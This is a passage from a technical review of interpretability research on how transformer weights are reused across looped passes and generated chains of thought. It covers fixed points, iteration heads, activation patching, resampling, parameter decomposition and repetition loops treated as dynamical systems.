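To find out what causes the difference, Blayney and colleagues ran untrained 12-layer models with and without re-injection. Without it, no model settled. With it, models settled under most arrangements of the normalisation steps, which rescale the state, but not under Ouro's arrangement. A partial explanation comes from writing the update as

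x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

where x_t is the state after pass t, e is the encoded text and R contains everything nonlinear. In a model without re-injection, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part carries the old state forward at full size. Re-injection mixes the old state with the text through a trained matrix, which typically shrinks the state. In three converted models, including the Llama, the largest eigenvalue of A had a size of about 0.5. (The equation doesn't apply to Huginn and Ouro, which also normalise the state itself.)

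They then tested this in small Parcae-style models by replacing A with a single number and training with at most 16 passes. When the number was 0.25, attention behaved the same way up to pass 128 as it had at pass 16. When it was 1, the state kept growing, attention drifted and predictions got worse after pass 16. Little else differed between the models, so this is good evidence that a stable loop helps layers do the same job on each pass.

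Ouro also shows a change between the first pass and later ones that does not depend on long runs. Blayney and colleagues applied its output layer to the state after each layer and scored the resulting answers. In later passes, accuracy starts high, falls in the early layers and then recovers, because those layers first have to turn the previous pass's prediction back into a form the middle layers can use. On the first pass, they receive plain token vectors, so there is no prediction to convert.

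### Graph walks at uneven speed

The graph-following models of Wu and colleagues let us measure how much progress each pass makes. In each graph, every node has one arrow leading out and one leading in. The input lists the arrows, a starting node and the number of steps, which is always eight. One type of model runs a two-layer block eight times, and another runs it six times. The training loss depended only on the final answer.

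Wu and colleagues applied the output layer after every pass to see which node the model would output. If each pass did the same thing, an eight-pass model would advance one node per pass. Some walks went like this, but others mostly advanced two nodes per pass. The six-pass models, which can't finish at one node per pass, advanced at irregular speeds. Once the models reached the answer, they stayed there, even when run to pass 16. The state settles in these models too, so someone who studied only the late passes would see the layer doing the same job each time.

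An intermediate readout may not show everything the layers are doing, so Wu and colleagues also intervened. They let a six-pass model finish, at which point its state h_6 contained the answer. Then they froze its weights and trained a linear map J that altered the state before one extra pass through the block F:

h_7 = F(J(h_6))

They trained one version of J to make the extra pass name the next node, and another to make it name the node after that. The results on new graphs were:

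| Map before the extra pass | Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | One node further | 48.2% |
| One-step map | One node further | 99.6% |
| Two-step map | Two nodes further | 98.2% |

J can't move from node to node on its own, because it changes each token's vector separately and so can't look up an arrow stored at another token. J is also limited by what the block has learned. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models from the same starting weights. During training, they checked one model in each pair only after the last pass and required the other to advance exactly one node on every pass.

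| Training checked | One step with J | Two steps with J |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every pass | 100% | 13.2% |

If the map did the computation itself, it should have succeeded about equally in both. The comparison also shows that training can make a layer's job more uniform across passes. When run for an extra pass without J, the models checked at every pass advance one more node, while the others stay at the answer.

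The control weakens within a few passes. Applying the one-step map before two successive passes gave the right node 93.6% of the time. In a separate test of longer runs, accuracy at the third pass was 56.3% for the one-step map and 23.6% for the two-step map. Each map probably leaves the state slightly different from the states the block was trained on, and the errors add up.

### What attention contributes to the change

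An attention head multiplies its mixing proportions, the attention pattern α, by the values V. Wu and colleagues separated α and V by patching between runs on different graphs. In run 1, the current node is C, which has an arrow to D. In run 2, the current node is A, which has an arrow to B, but the graph also has an arrow from C to E. The normal answers are D for run 1 and B for run 2.

If we copy only the attention pattern α from run 1 into run 2, the head should read the entry for C from run 2's graph, which gives E. If we copy the whole output αV instead, that should carry over D from run 1. In the six-pass models, copying the pattern gave E 77.8% of the time, and copying the output gave D 80.9% of the time. In the larger Ouro, lightly fine-tuned to track who holds a letter as people pass it on, the rates were 71.1% and 93.8%. The pattern therefore determines which entry the head reads.

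To test whether the pattern also determines the number of steps, researchers swapped patterns between a one-step run and a two-step run on the same graph, leaving each run's values unchanged. Two-step patterns raised the share of two-step answers in the one-step run from 0.1% to 65.9%. One-step patterns raised the share of one-step answers in the two-step run from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models chosen because they showed both one-step and two-step runs, so they don't indicate how common the mechanism is.

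Attention is only part of the explanation. Without J, these models advanced one step on the extra pass 39.2% of the time. Giving them only the attention patterns from a run with the one-step map raised this to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the map itself.

The trained query and key matrices are identical in all these runs, so the different patterns come entirely from the different states.

### The same layer in two frames of reference

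Wang and Reid compared uses of the same layers more systematically with the Jacobian lens. It takes the Jacobian of a later target with respect to one layer's output and averages it over many texts, in this case 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. The resulting matrix gives the typical effect on the target of a small change at that layer. If each use of a layer is counted separately, the larger Ouro model has 192 layers and Huginn with 16 passes has 68.

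When the target was Ouro's final output, uses of the same layer on different passes had an average cosine similarity of 0.676 (identical maps would score 1), compared with 0.711 for all pairs of layers. This small gap is weak evidence because two uses of one layer are at least 48 layers apart, while the overall average includes close neighbours. The change in similarity with distance is stronger evidence. Similarity was 0.989 for adjacent layers, 0.804 at a distance of 48 and 0.087 at 190, with no rise at multiples of 48, where both members of a pair are the same layer.

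The picture changes when each use has a target at the same distance ahead of it, such as the end of its own pass.

| Uses compared | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Same distance from their targets | 0.885 | 0.9991 |
| Different distances from their targets | 0.716 | 0.43 |

The two results are compatible. Suppose each pass of a loop rotates the state by 30 degrees and does nothing else. If we measure the effect of each use of the weights at the end of its own pass, every use gives the same 30-degree rotation, so the similarity is 1. If we measure at the end of the fourth pass instead, a change that enters at pass 1 is rotated by 120 degrees and one that enters at pass 4 by 30 degrees. These rotations differ by 90 degrees, so their similarity is 0. The weights do the same thing on every pass, but their effect on the final output depends on how many passes follow.

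Huginn's figure of 0.9991 comes from comparing maps ending at pass 8 with maps ending at pass 12. Most of its states have probably almost settled by then, and the same weights at the same state must give the same Jacobian. The agreement therefore largely results from the fixed points and is weak evidence about the first few passes. In Ouro, similarity also rises as the passes converge, reaching 0.988 between the third and fourth.

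An average over texts can also hide differences between them. A block that advances one node on half of its inputs and two nodes on the other half could have the same average map on every pass. Even if the map is the same on every pass, the content can differ. On Ouro's first pass over "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the middle layers. On the second pass, it showed "Italy" in the same layers.

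### Errors that unrolling can hide

To record each use separately, Wang and Reid gave every execution of a layer its own place in the unrolled model. An ordinary recording tool attaches to the layer itself, so each pass overwrites the previous one and only the last remains. They describe three further mistakes that corrupt the results without producing an error message:

- Huginn's code can run some passes without tracking gradients. If the analyst supplies the number of passes as a single figure, it runs all of them this way, and every Jacobian through the loop comes out as zero.
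- Huginn starts each run from a new random state. Unless the analyst fixes the random seed, the average mixes different computations.
- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by running layers again during the backward pass. The repeat runs trigger the recorders too, so the pass counts no longer match.

Four checks are easy to reuse. A layer should give different activations on each pass, the Jacobian should be nonzero on every pass, two runs with the same seed should match exactly, and the last state in the unrolled model should reproduce the original model's output.

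### Orbits and drifts

Not every state settles, even in Huginn. Geiping and colleagues noticed that some states circle indefinitely, particularly on numerical reasoning prompts, and others drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues looked for both behaviours over 128 passes on a full set of maths questions. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With a long system prompt describing an AI persona, the figure rose to 0.14%, and 2.81% of questions contained at least one such token. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise. The exact percentages are uncertain because the detection thresholds were chosen by eye, but unsettled tokens were rare under every setting tried. Even on the question where a state circled most widely, attention behaved much the same way on each pass.

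Such motion may matter in other models. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained tiny looped networks to decide whether a signal was positive or negative and to remember the decision after the signal stopped. Ten networks with different starting weights all reached 100% accuracy. Kim then applied increasing evidence against a stored decision and tracked its fixed point. In five networks, the fixed point merged with an unstable one and vanished. In another, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state circled about once every 42 passes until stronger evidence drove it away. One network kept both decisions stable throughout, and three had only one stable state.

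The linear part of the update shrank the state to 0.90 of its size in all of these networks. A shrinking linear part, like the A in the equation above, therefore doesn't guarantee that the full network settles. The task doesn't determine how a layer behaves over many passes either, since changing only the starting weights changed the behavior here.

Researchers disagree about whether oscillations are useful. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied a small looped model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Near a solution, the model's state switches sides of the fixed point on each pass while slowly approaching it. A mode with an eigenvalue of −0.98 would behave like this, and a disturbance along it takes 114 passes to shrink to a tenth of its size, compared with 22 for an eigenvalue of 0.9. One slow mode can therefore delay the settling of the whole state.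 When Park and Rusch factored it out, the median settling time fell from 218 layer executions to 162.

This suggests that the flipping is a nuisance, but another of their experiments suggests that it is useful. Halving the flipping part of every update, starting before the model's answer had stabilised, lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points. Removing the same amount of movement in a direction that didn't oscillate lowered it by 1.1 points. Halving the flipping only after the answer had stabilised did not lower accuracy.

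The late flipping seems to be useless. The evidence that early flipping helps is weaker, because the 95% interval for the loss (0.6 to 13.1 points) overlaps the control's (0 to 2.8). As with other ablations, the damage may also come from the unusual state the change creates.

### Measurements to make before calling a job constant

The analyst should first specify which effect to compare, because a layer can have the same effect on the end of its own pass each time but different effects on the answer, as in the rotating loop. Jacobians can test either effect. The analyst should compute them for individual texts as well as on average, and should include in the comparison uses at mismatched positions and different layers the same distance apart.

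Researchers should measure settling separately for each token, comparing its state at each pass with its state well beyond the last pass of interest. They should then report results separately for the passes before and after the answer stabilises. If the layer appears to do the same job only after the answer stabilises, they should limit the claim to those passes.

A more direct test moves a layer's attention pattern from one pass to another. If the layer does the same job on both, the output should barely change. Wu and colleagues ran a version of this test as a control in Ouro. When asked for eight transfers of the letter, the model got none of 256 answers right without a steering map. It got 248 right when the fourth-pass patterns of 16 heads were copied in from a steered run, but none when the patterns came from the wrong pass. For this task, at least, those heads did different work on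 different passes.

Ablating a layer's contribution on one pass at a time is also useful, but the ablation has to remove enough of the state. Wang and Reid removed the direction for one key concept from Ouro's middle layers on the second pass, and all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best described the state at each position, only six stayed correct, compared with 37 when they removed ten random directions on the second, third and fourth passes. The later passes could rebuild a single missing concept from the rest of the state, so the narrow ablation made the second pass look unnecessary.

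## Following a weight through a chain of thought

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once per token, so the loop closes only when a generated token goes back in as input. Each step of generation maps the current text to a slightly longer one:

p_t = M(x_1, …, x_t)

x_{t+1} ~ p_t

(x_1, …, x_t) → (x_1, …, x_t, x_{t+1})

Here M is the transformer with all its trained weights, and p_t gives a probability for each possible next token. The sign ~ means the model draws the next token at random with those probabilities. M is the same at every step, so a 1,000-token chain of thought uses each weight in the layers at 1,000 steps. Early uses can affect later ones through the tokens they helped produce.

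### The text as the complete state

To save work, models usually store the keys and values from earlier positions in a cache. The text determines everything in the cache, even though the cache looks like a hidden state. Because of the causal mask, the activations at position 50 depend only on the weights and on tokens 1 to 50. If we delete the cache and run the same text again, we get the same activations, apart from rounding. The text so far is therefore the complete state of the computation, and two runs that reach the same text have the same probabilities for everything that follows.

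There are two exceptions. If an analyst edits activations during a run, the cache holds values that the text alone wouldn't produce. The same happens if a model drops old tokens from its context but keeps later activations that depended on them.

A complete state can still be inconvenient to compute with. *Autoregressive + Chain of Thought = Recurrent* gives the example of reporting whether the nth Fibonacci number is greater than 1,000. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two, so a model that writes the numbers out needs only one addition per step. If it writes only "no" each time, the length of the text still determines n, and therefore the next answer, but the model can't get the next number by adding two earlier tokens.

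The text can also determine a computation without revealing it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models solved complex problems with dots in place of a meaningful chain of thought. In a related study, the deeper layers still encoded the missing steps. Someone reading the dots has the complete state but can't tell from it what the model is computing.

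Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of the dots to extra computational depth. This seems wrong for a fixed row of dots, because the model receives the same dots whatever it has computed, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. The dots give the model more positions to work at in parallel, but only tokens that vary with the result allow more steps in sequence.

### The iteration head

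The clearest case of weights that keep one role throughout a generated text comes from very small models. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers, and one attention head in each, on tasks of the form

s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the current input and s_t is a running state. In the parity task, the inputs are zeros and ones and F adds them modulo 2, so the last state says whether the number of ones is odd. The model reads the whole input and an end-of-input marker, then writes out every state in turn.

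In one example, the input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the marker is at position 5, not counting an opening token that names the task. To produce the third state, the model works at position 7, which holds the second state. The first attention layer finds the marker and retrieves its position. The first MLP, together with the query and key matrices of the second layer, then computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, and the second attention layer fetches the input at position 3. The previous state is the token at the current position, so the residual stream already carries it. The second MLP combines the previous state and the current input into the new state.

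| State to write | Current position | Position fetched | Previous state | Current input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the first step, the marker stands for the starting state, 0. The positions and values change from row to row, but each group of weights does the same thing in all four rows. Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement of the two attention layers an iteration head.

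They worked the circuit out in theory and then found it in trained networks. The attention patterns barely differed between inputs of the same length. Forcing the attention to follow the ideal patterns left accuracy perfect. Blocking the first head's attention to the marker, or the second head's attention to the current input, reduced accuracy to near chance.

A retraining test supports the division of labour between the layers. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy its input, a task in which the new state is x_t. They then retrained only the second MLP on parity, and the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. The other layers must already have been supplying both the current input and the previous state, although copying doesn't need the previous state. In more general settings, however, the second MLP shared the work of computing F with the second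 layer's value and output matrices and the final output matrix.

The task also doesn't force a network to learn an iteration head. With small vectors, the position subtraction is difficult, and some networks attended only to every second input, apparently because the first layer had already copied each input to the next position. A single-layer network also learned to write correct chains for parity, using a circuit that can't be an iteration head.

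### State tracking in larger models

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked for similar stability in a model like GPT-2. In their hardest task, the input is a series of rearrangements of five objects, each chosen from a set of 60 rearrangements. After each one, the model has to write the combined rearrangement so far. This is always one of the same 60, so there are 60 possible states.

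At every step, Zhang and colleagues patched in activations from a run with a different correct answer. Nearly the same components mattered at each step. These were the first MLP at the position of the current input and the late MLPs at the last position. The last MLP contributed 72% of the rise in the correct state's score. There are 3,600 combinations of input and previous state, and 60 of them lead to each new state. Many neurons in the late MLPs responded mainly to combinations that lead to the same new state. Zhang and colleagues could assign 90% of the last MLP's neurons to a state in this way, but only 39% of the neurons two layers earlier.

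Attention varied more across steps than the MLPs did. Some heads carried the current input to the last position at every step. As the sequence grew, the separator between input and answer also began to collect information about the inputs, which later steps read from there. Studying only the first few steps would have given a correct description of the MLPs but an incomplete one of attention.

The model also takes its state from the text. When Zhang and colleagues wrote a false state into the text, accuracy on the next prediction fell to 0.017 if the false state was the most recent one, and otherwise stayed almost perfect. We would expect this drop if the model applies a stable rule, because in these tasks the same input always takes different states to different results, so correctly updating a false state gives a wrong answer.

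Accuracy rose to 0.896 after the model was trained on texts with such errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrained model recovers the true state from activations at the previous position, where it had computed the state before the false token appeared. If so, later layers get the right state from activations that the same text determines, even though someone reading the false token would get the wrong one.

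The stable role held only up to a certain sequence length. A version trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM got every sequence right at all of these lengths.

The results are less clear-cut in pretrained language models. Pan and colleagues describe studies of Llama-2 that found early attention heads moving information between related concepts, and neurons holding partial results, such as the carried digit in a sum. They also describe evidence that Llama-2 works through the written steps while also predicting an answer directly from the question, and combines the two in later layers. A weight in such a model may contribute to the written calculation at one token and the direct prediction at another, or to both at the same token.

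### Two routes from a weight to the answer

When a model generates text before answering, a weight affects the final answer by changing both how the model processes a given text and which text it writes. Suppose a model writes one intermediate token, either "a" or "b", and then answers, using a certain weight in both steps.

| | Original weight | Weight raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing "a" | 0.50 | 0.60 |
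| Probability of a correct answer after "a" | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Probability of a correct answer after "b" | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Probability of a correct answer overall | 0.50 | 0.57 |

For either text, the larger weight makes a correct answer slightly less likely. But it also makes the model write the helpful token more often, which makes a correct answer more likely overall. An analysis that holds the text fixed would therefore get the sign of this weight's effect wrong.

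Backpropagation captures only the first route. A slightly larger weight changes the token probabilities smoothly, but the token in any one run either stays the same or switches to another. The token's derivative with respect to the weight is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the switch happens. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't help, because that choice also changes abruptly.

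### Holding the text fixed

It is still easiest to start by holding the text fixed. The model can process a finished text in one parallel run, which is a feed-forward computation with ordinary gradients. The analyst can then ask which components produced a particular token, given the tokens before it.

A long text has too many tokens to trace every one. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds one circuit for each sentence of reasoning, using only selected tokens. It first drops the tokens the model was most certain about, then ranks the rest by a score that combines the model's uncertainty with an estimate of each token's influence on the sentence.

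Leaving out the tokens a model is confident about saves a great deal of computation, but those tokens can be important to the calculation. A well-trained network with an iteration head is almost certain of every state it writes, and the whole calculation depends on those states. For tasks of this kind, the analyst should keep the tokens that hold intermediate results, however predictable they are.

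### Patching activations from many steps

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) extended activation patching to a whole chain of thought in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. In one run, the prompt contained a worked example with reasoning, so the model reasoned before answering. In the other, the example gave only an answer, so the model answered without reasoning first.

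For each reasoning token and attention head, Dura and colleagues copied the head's output into the second run at the position just after "The answer is". They measured how far the predictions there moved towards those of the run with reasoning. No single head produced a meaningful shift, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group and patched the chosen heads together. This moved the predictions substantially towards the run with reasoning. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the shift.

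They also set the chosen heads to zero at every generated token, to see whether the model needed them.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy on bare equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63% | 34.38% |
| Chosen by patching | 0% | 9.38% |
| Chosen by their response to random activations | 12.50% | 18.75% |
| Chosen at random | 37.50% | 34.38% |

The score fell to zero, but the third row is the more demanding comparison. Removing heads chosen because they react strongly to meaningless activations did nearly as much damage, a difference of four problems out of 32. Some of the damage probably comes from removing sensitive heads in general. Without the originally chosen heads, the model also did worse on bare equations, and its failures included losing the answer format and mixing in numbers from the example. Dura and colleagues therefore describe these heads as supporting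 several overlapping functions besides reasoning.

The experiments also don't test what each head did at its own step. The patches take activations from many steps but insert them all at one position, so they test what those activations can do to the answer there. The ablations remove a head from every step, so they can't separate its effects at different steps. A direct test would ablate a head at one token or sentence of the reasoning and leave it intact elsewhere.

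Scanning all the heads is also slow. One token took about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a reasoning text of 4,200 tokens would take about 35 hours, even for a model this small.

### Resampling from a changed sentence

To include the second route, the analyst has to let the model write new text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues did this in *Thought Anchors* (2025) with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reason at length. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

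For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that started just before it and 100 that kept it, then compared the final answers. The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only the replacements that clearly differed in meaning. The importance of a sentence is the distance between the two distributions of answers.

An older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Sentences that did calculations mattered most by this measure. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked mattered most. The two results are consistent if an earlier plan had already made the calculation almost inevitable. The calculation changes the model's immediate answer, but the plan determines whether the model does the calculation.

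Bogdan and colleagues also measured how one sentence affects later ones without resampling. They kept the text fixed, blocked all attention from later tokens to that sentence, and recorded how much the later predictions changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also includes effects that pass through changes in the text. Bogdan and colleagues call what blocking measures a direct effect, but it is direct only in the sense that it doesn't depend on changes to the text. Blocking also changes the activations of the sentences in between, which can affect later predictions.

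Some attention heads consistently attended mainly to a few earlier sentences, often ones that stated a plan or expressed doubt. Removing these heads lowered accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads. This connects the important sentences to parts of the model, but not yet to particular weights at particular steps.

An analyst could make that connection by ablating a component while the model writes one sentence, restoring it, and resampling the rest. If the analyst recomputes the cache from the new text before resampling, only the wording can carry the effect forward. If the analyst keeps the cache, the altered activations can carry the effect too. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the effect passes through the wording. This takes a lot of compute. The analyst needs many samples because one changed token can change the rest of the text, and a hundred continuations for each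 of 144 sentences is already 14,400 for a single solution, before testing any components.

### Estimating gradients through sampled text

Gradients could in principle test all components together. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to estimate gradients through random choices, the policy gradient. Let R be the probability of a correct answer after a given text, and let w be the weight. Then

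d(average R)/dw = average of [R × d log p(text)/dw] + average of [dR/dw]

The first term covers how changing the weight affects which text the model writes, and the second covers the effect of that change when the text is fixed. Ordinary backpropagation can compute d log p(text)/dw because the calculation needs only the probability of a text that the model has already written.

In the example with "a" and "b", raising the weight by 0.1 raised the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.6, a slope of 1. The derivative of the log-probability is therefore 1/0.5 = 2 for "a" and −2 for "b". Multiplying by R gives 1.8 for "a" and −0.2 for "b", which average 0.8. The second term is −0.1, so the total is 0.7, which matches the rise of 0.07 in the table for a weight increase of 0.1.

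These estimates are noisy. Individual texts in the example give either 1.8 or −0.2, so it takes about 160 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value of 0.8. The log-probability of a long chain of thought is a sum over thousands of tokens, which usually makes the noise much worse.

A proposed method for finding circuits would apply this estimator to a model's components. Each component has a setting between 1, which gives it its normal value, and 0, which gives it the value it takes on a corrupted input. The method samples texts from the partly corrupted model, estimates the gradient with respect to every setting, and averages the results over several levels of corruption. Giving a component a separate setting at each step would measure the effect of each use. The method's author had not implemented it and acknowledged that the estimates might be too erratic for long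 chains. Resampling with and without a component might then be more reliable, though it tests only one component at a time.

### Components with an importance at each token

All these methods start from units that the architecture supplies, such as heads and MLPs. Parameter decomposition instead splits the trained weights into new parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which the parts must add up to the original weights. Each part should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models.

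Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

V_c determines what a subcomponent responds to, and U_c determines what it adds to the output. A second network estimates the importance of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 to 1. An importance of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, shouldn't change the model's output. Training tests this by removing unimportant subcomponents, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each token.

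Splitting weights into a sum of subcomponents is attractive for reused weights because it can separate the roles of a single weight. A weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.8 from one subcomponent and −0.3 from another. If the first matters at some tokens and the second at others, the analyst can describe two consistent roles instead of a single confusing one.

The two-unit network described earlier shows how a step-by-step record would look. Its matrix splits into a part containing b and a part containing −a. With 2y_1 + y_3 as the output, the b part matters at steps 1 and 3, and the −a part matters at step 2. The b part has an importance of 1 at both of its steps, but removing it at step 1 lowers the output, while removing it at step 3 raises the output. Importance therefore shows when a part is in use, but the analyst still has to find out what it contributes.

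The existing decomposition also has weaknesses that affect this purpose. With all its subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71, but keeping only the important ones raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02. A longer search for damaging combinations found sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changed the output drastically. In some decompositions, one subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or negative. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped subcomponents into larger mechanisms, they used only links within a single token position, which would miss a mechanism whose parts act at different steps.

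Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the approach to larger models by decomposing one matrix at a time. They tied each part of the matrix to a feature of the model's activations, and that feature switches the part on or off at each token. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked the odd one out of five examples 62% of the time. With the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 20% of the time, which is the rate of guessing. Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small and Qwen-3-8B.

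None of these three studies decomposed a recurrent network. Braun and colleagues present their framework as independent of architecture, so it could in principle apply to one. The nearest recurrent work is *ParaRNN* (2026), which builds a network from small recurrent networks whose units interact only within their own group. This design makes the recurrent matrix easier to read, but it doesn't decompose an already trained matrix. Removing part of W at one step in an existing network alters the hidden state at every later step, so small errors in the importance estimates could build up over a long sequence.

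The method is also largely untested on generated text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared passages generated by the original and decomposed models, but they measured each part's importance on existing text, which leaves out the part's effect on which words the model generates. A network with an iteration head would make a good first test, because we know what the method should find. The same parts of the attention matrices should matter at every generated state, and retraining the second MLP to switch the task from copying to parity should leave those parts unchanged.

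## Generated text as a dynamical system

Several researchers have looked for fixed points, cycles and chaos in language models that take their own output as input. The main difficulty is that the state is the whole text so far, so it grows with every token. A model that repeats a phrase is in a new state after each repetition, because its context holds one more copy. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that a claim about a loop in generated text is therefore only about the recent tokens.

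### Paraphrases that alternate

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by discarding the old text after each round. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text, then to paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round started from only the latest version, so an earlier state could return exactly. Their main English test used 1,000 sentences and eight models.

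The versions soon began to alternate between two wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini switched from "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and back. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one two rounds earlier and subtracted the average edit distance from 1, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86, so most cycles were only approximate. A text that stopped changing would also score 1, but comparisons between all pairs of rounds showed that odd-numbered versions resembled each other, as did even-numbered ones.

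The cycles persisted at higher temperatures, when the prompt switched randomly among four options, and when four different models alternated. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attractor isn't confined to one model's parameters. A mechanism specific to one model's weights can't explain a cycle that continues when models alternate, though models trained on similar text may well share the same tendencies.

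The paraphrasing task seems to explain more of the cycling. The previous version of a text is always a valid paraphrase of the current one, so returning to it is an easy way to follow the instruction. When each new version had to differ from both of the previous two, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

The rule for updating the context also matters when the old text stays. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran GPT-4o-mini on its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text partway through. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters and the insertion was 400 tokens long, about 36% of runs left their original type of output and were still away from it at the end. When the loop kept everything, about half did. The weights were the same in both cases. Even without an insertion, two runs of the same prompt ended differently about 35% of the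 time because of random sampling.

### Leaving a repetition loop

In ordinary generation, the old text stays in the context. Farid gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M 40 prompts each and had them generate 320 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended up repeating a phrase.

Random sampling can break such a loop. The sampler divides every token's score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. If the repeated token leads its only competitor by a gap of Δ, the chance of choosing the competitor is

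1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

With a gap of 2, this is 1.8% at T = 0.5 and 12% at T = 1. At low temperatures, the formula is close to e^(−Δ/T), which also describes how often random jolts knock a particle out of a well of depth Δ. Farid could calculate the escape probabilities exactly because the text is known for as long as the loop continues.

The formula follows almost directly from how sampling works, so its good fit to the measurements is not surprising. The growth of the gap is more informative. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle rose between the second and sixth cycles in all 36 loops that Farid compared, and its median rose from 0.36 to 2.33. At T = 0.5, that increase lowers the chance of leaving the loop at its weakest point from 33% to 0.9%. The two cycles contain the same tokens and use the same weights, but their scores differ because the context holds more copies of the phrase by the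 sixth cycle.

Because the gap levels off, every loop eventually ends at any temperature above zero. Suppose the gap settles at 3 and there is one chance to escape per cycle. The text then has an even chance of leaving the loop within 10 cycles at a temperature of about 1.1, and within 1,000 cycles at 0.41. Calling a loop an attractor at a given temperature therefore means little unless the length of text is also specified. Over Farid's 320 tokens, the median probability of staying in a loop was 0.89 at T = 0.31 in both models. It fell to one half at about T = 0.53 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Pythia.

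### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the growing context and the random choice of tokens. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single vector x and computes a probability for every possible next token. The procedure then averages the input vectors (embeddings) of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and replaces x with the result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the main model in the study, the state is a list of 896 numbers, and the same update replaces it at every step. The state can return exactly to an earlier value, so the usual search for fixed points and cycles applies.

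This model uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them, which gives the update a simple Jacobian:

J = (1/T) Σ_p J_net

J_net is the Jacobian of the network's final hidden state with respect to x. Σ_p is the covariance of the token embeddings under the current probabilities, and it is large when the probability is spread over tokens with different embeddings. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings −1 and 1, and T = 0.5. If they are equally probable, the covariance is 1 and the factor in front of J_net is 2. If one has a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.08, so the same network weights pass on a small difference 1/25 as strongly.

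Jones varied the temperature and added a constant "steering" vector to the residual stream at one layer. At some settings the loop settled into a cycle, and at others it appeared chaotic, with no detectable period and nearby states moving apart. The Lyapunov exponent is the average change per step in the logarithm of a tiny difference between two states, so a positive value means nearby runs separate. One loop had an exponent of 0.091, which means a small difference grows tenfold about every 25 steps.

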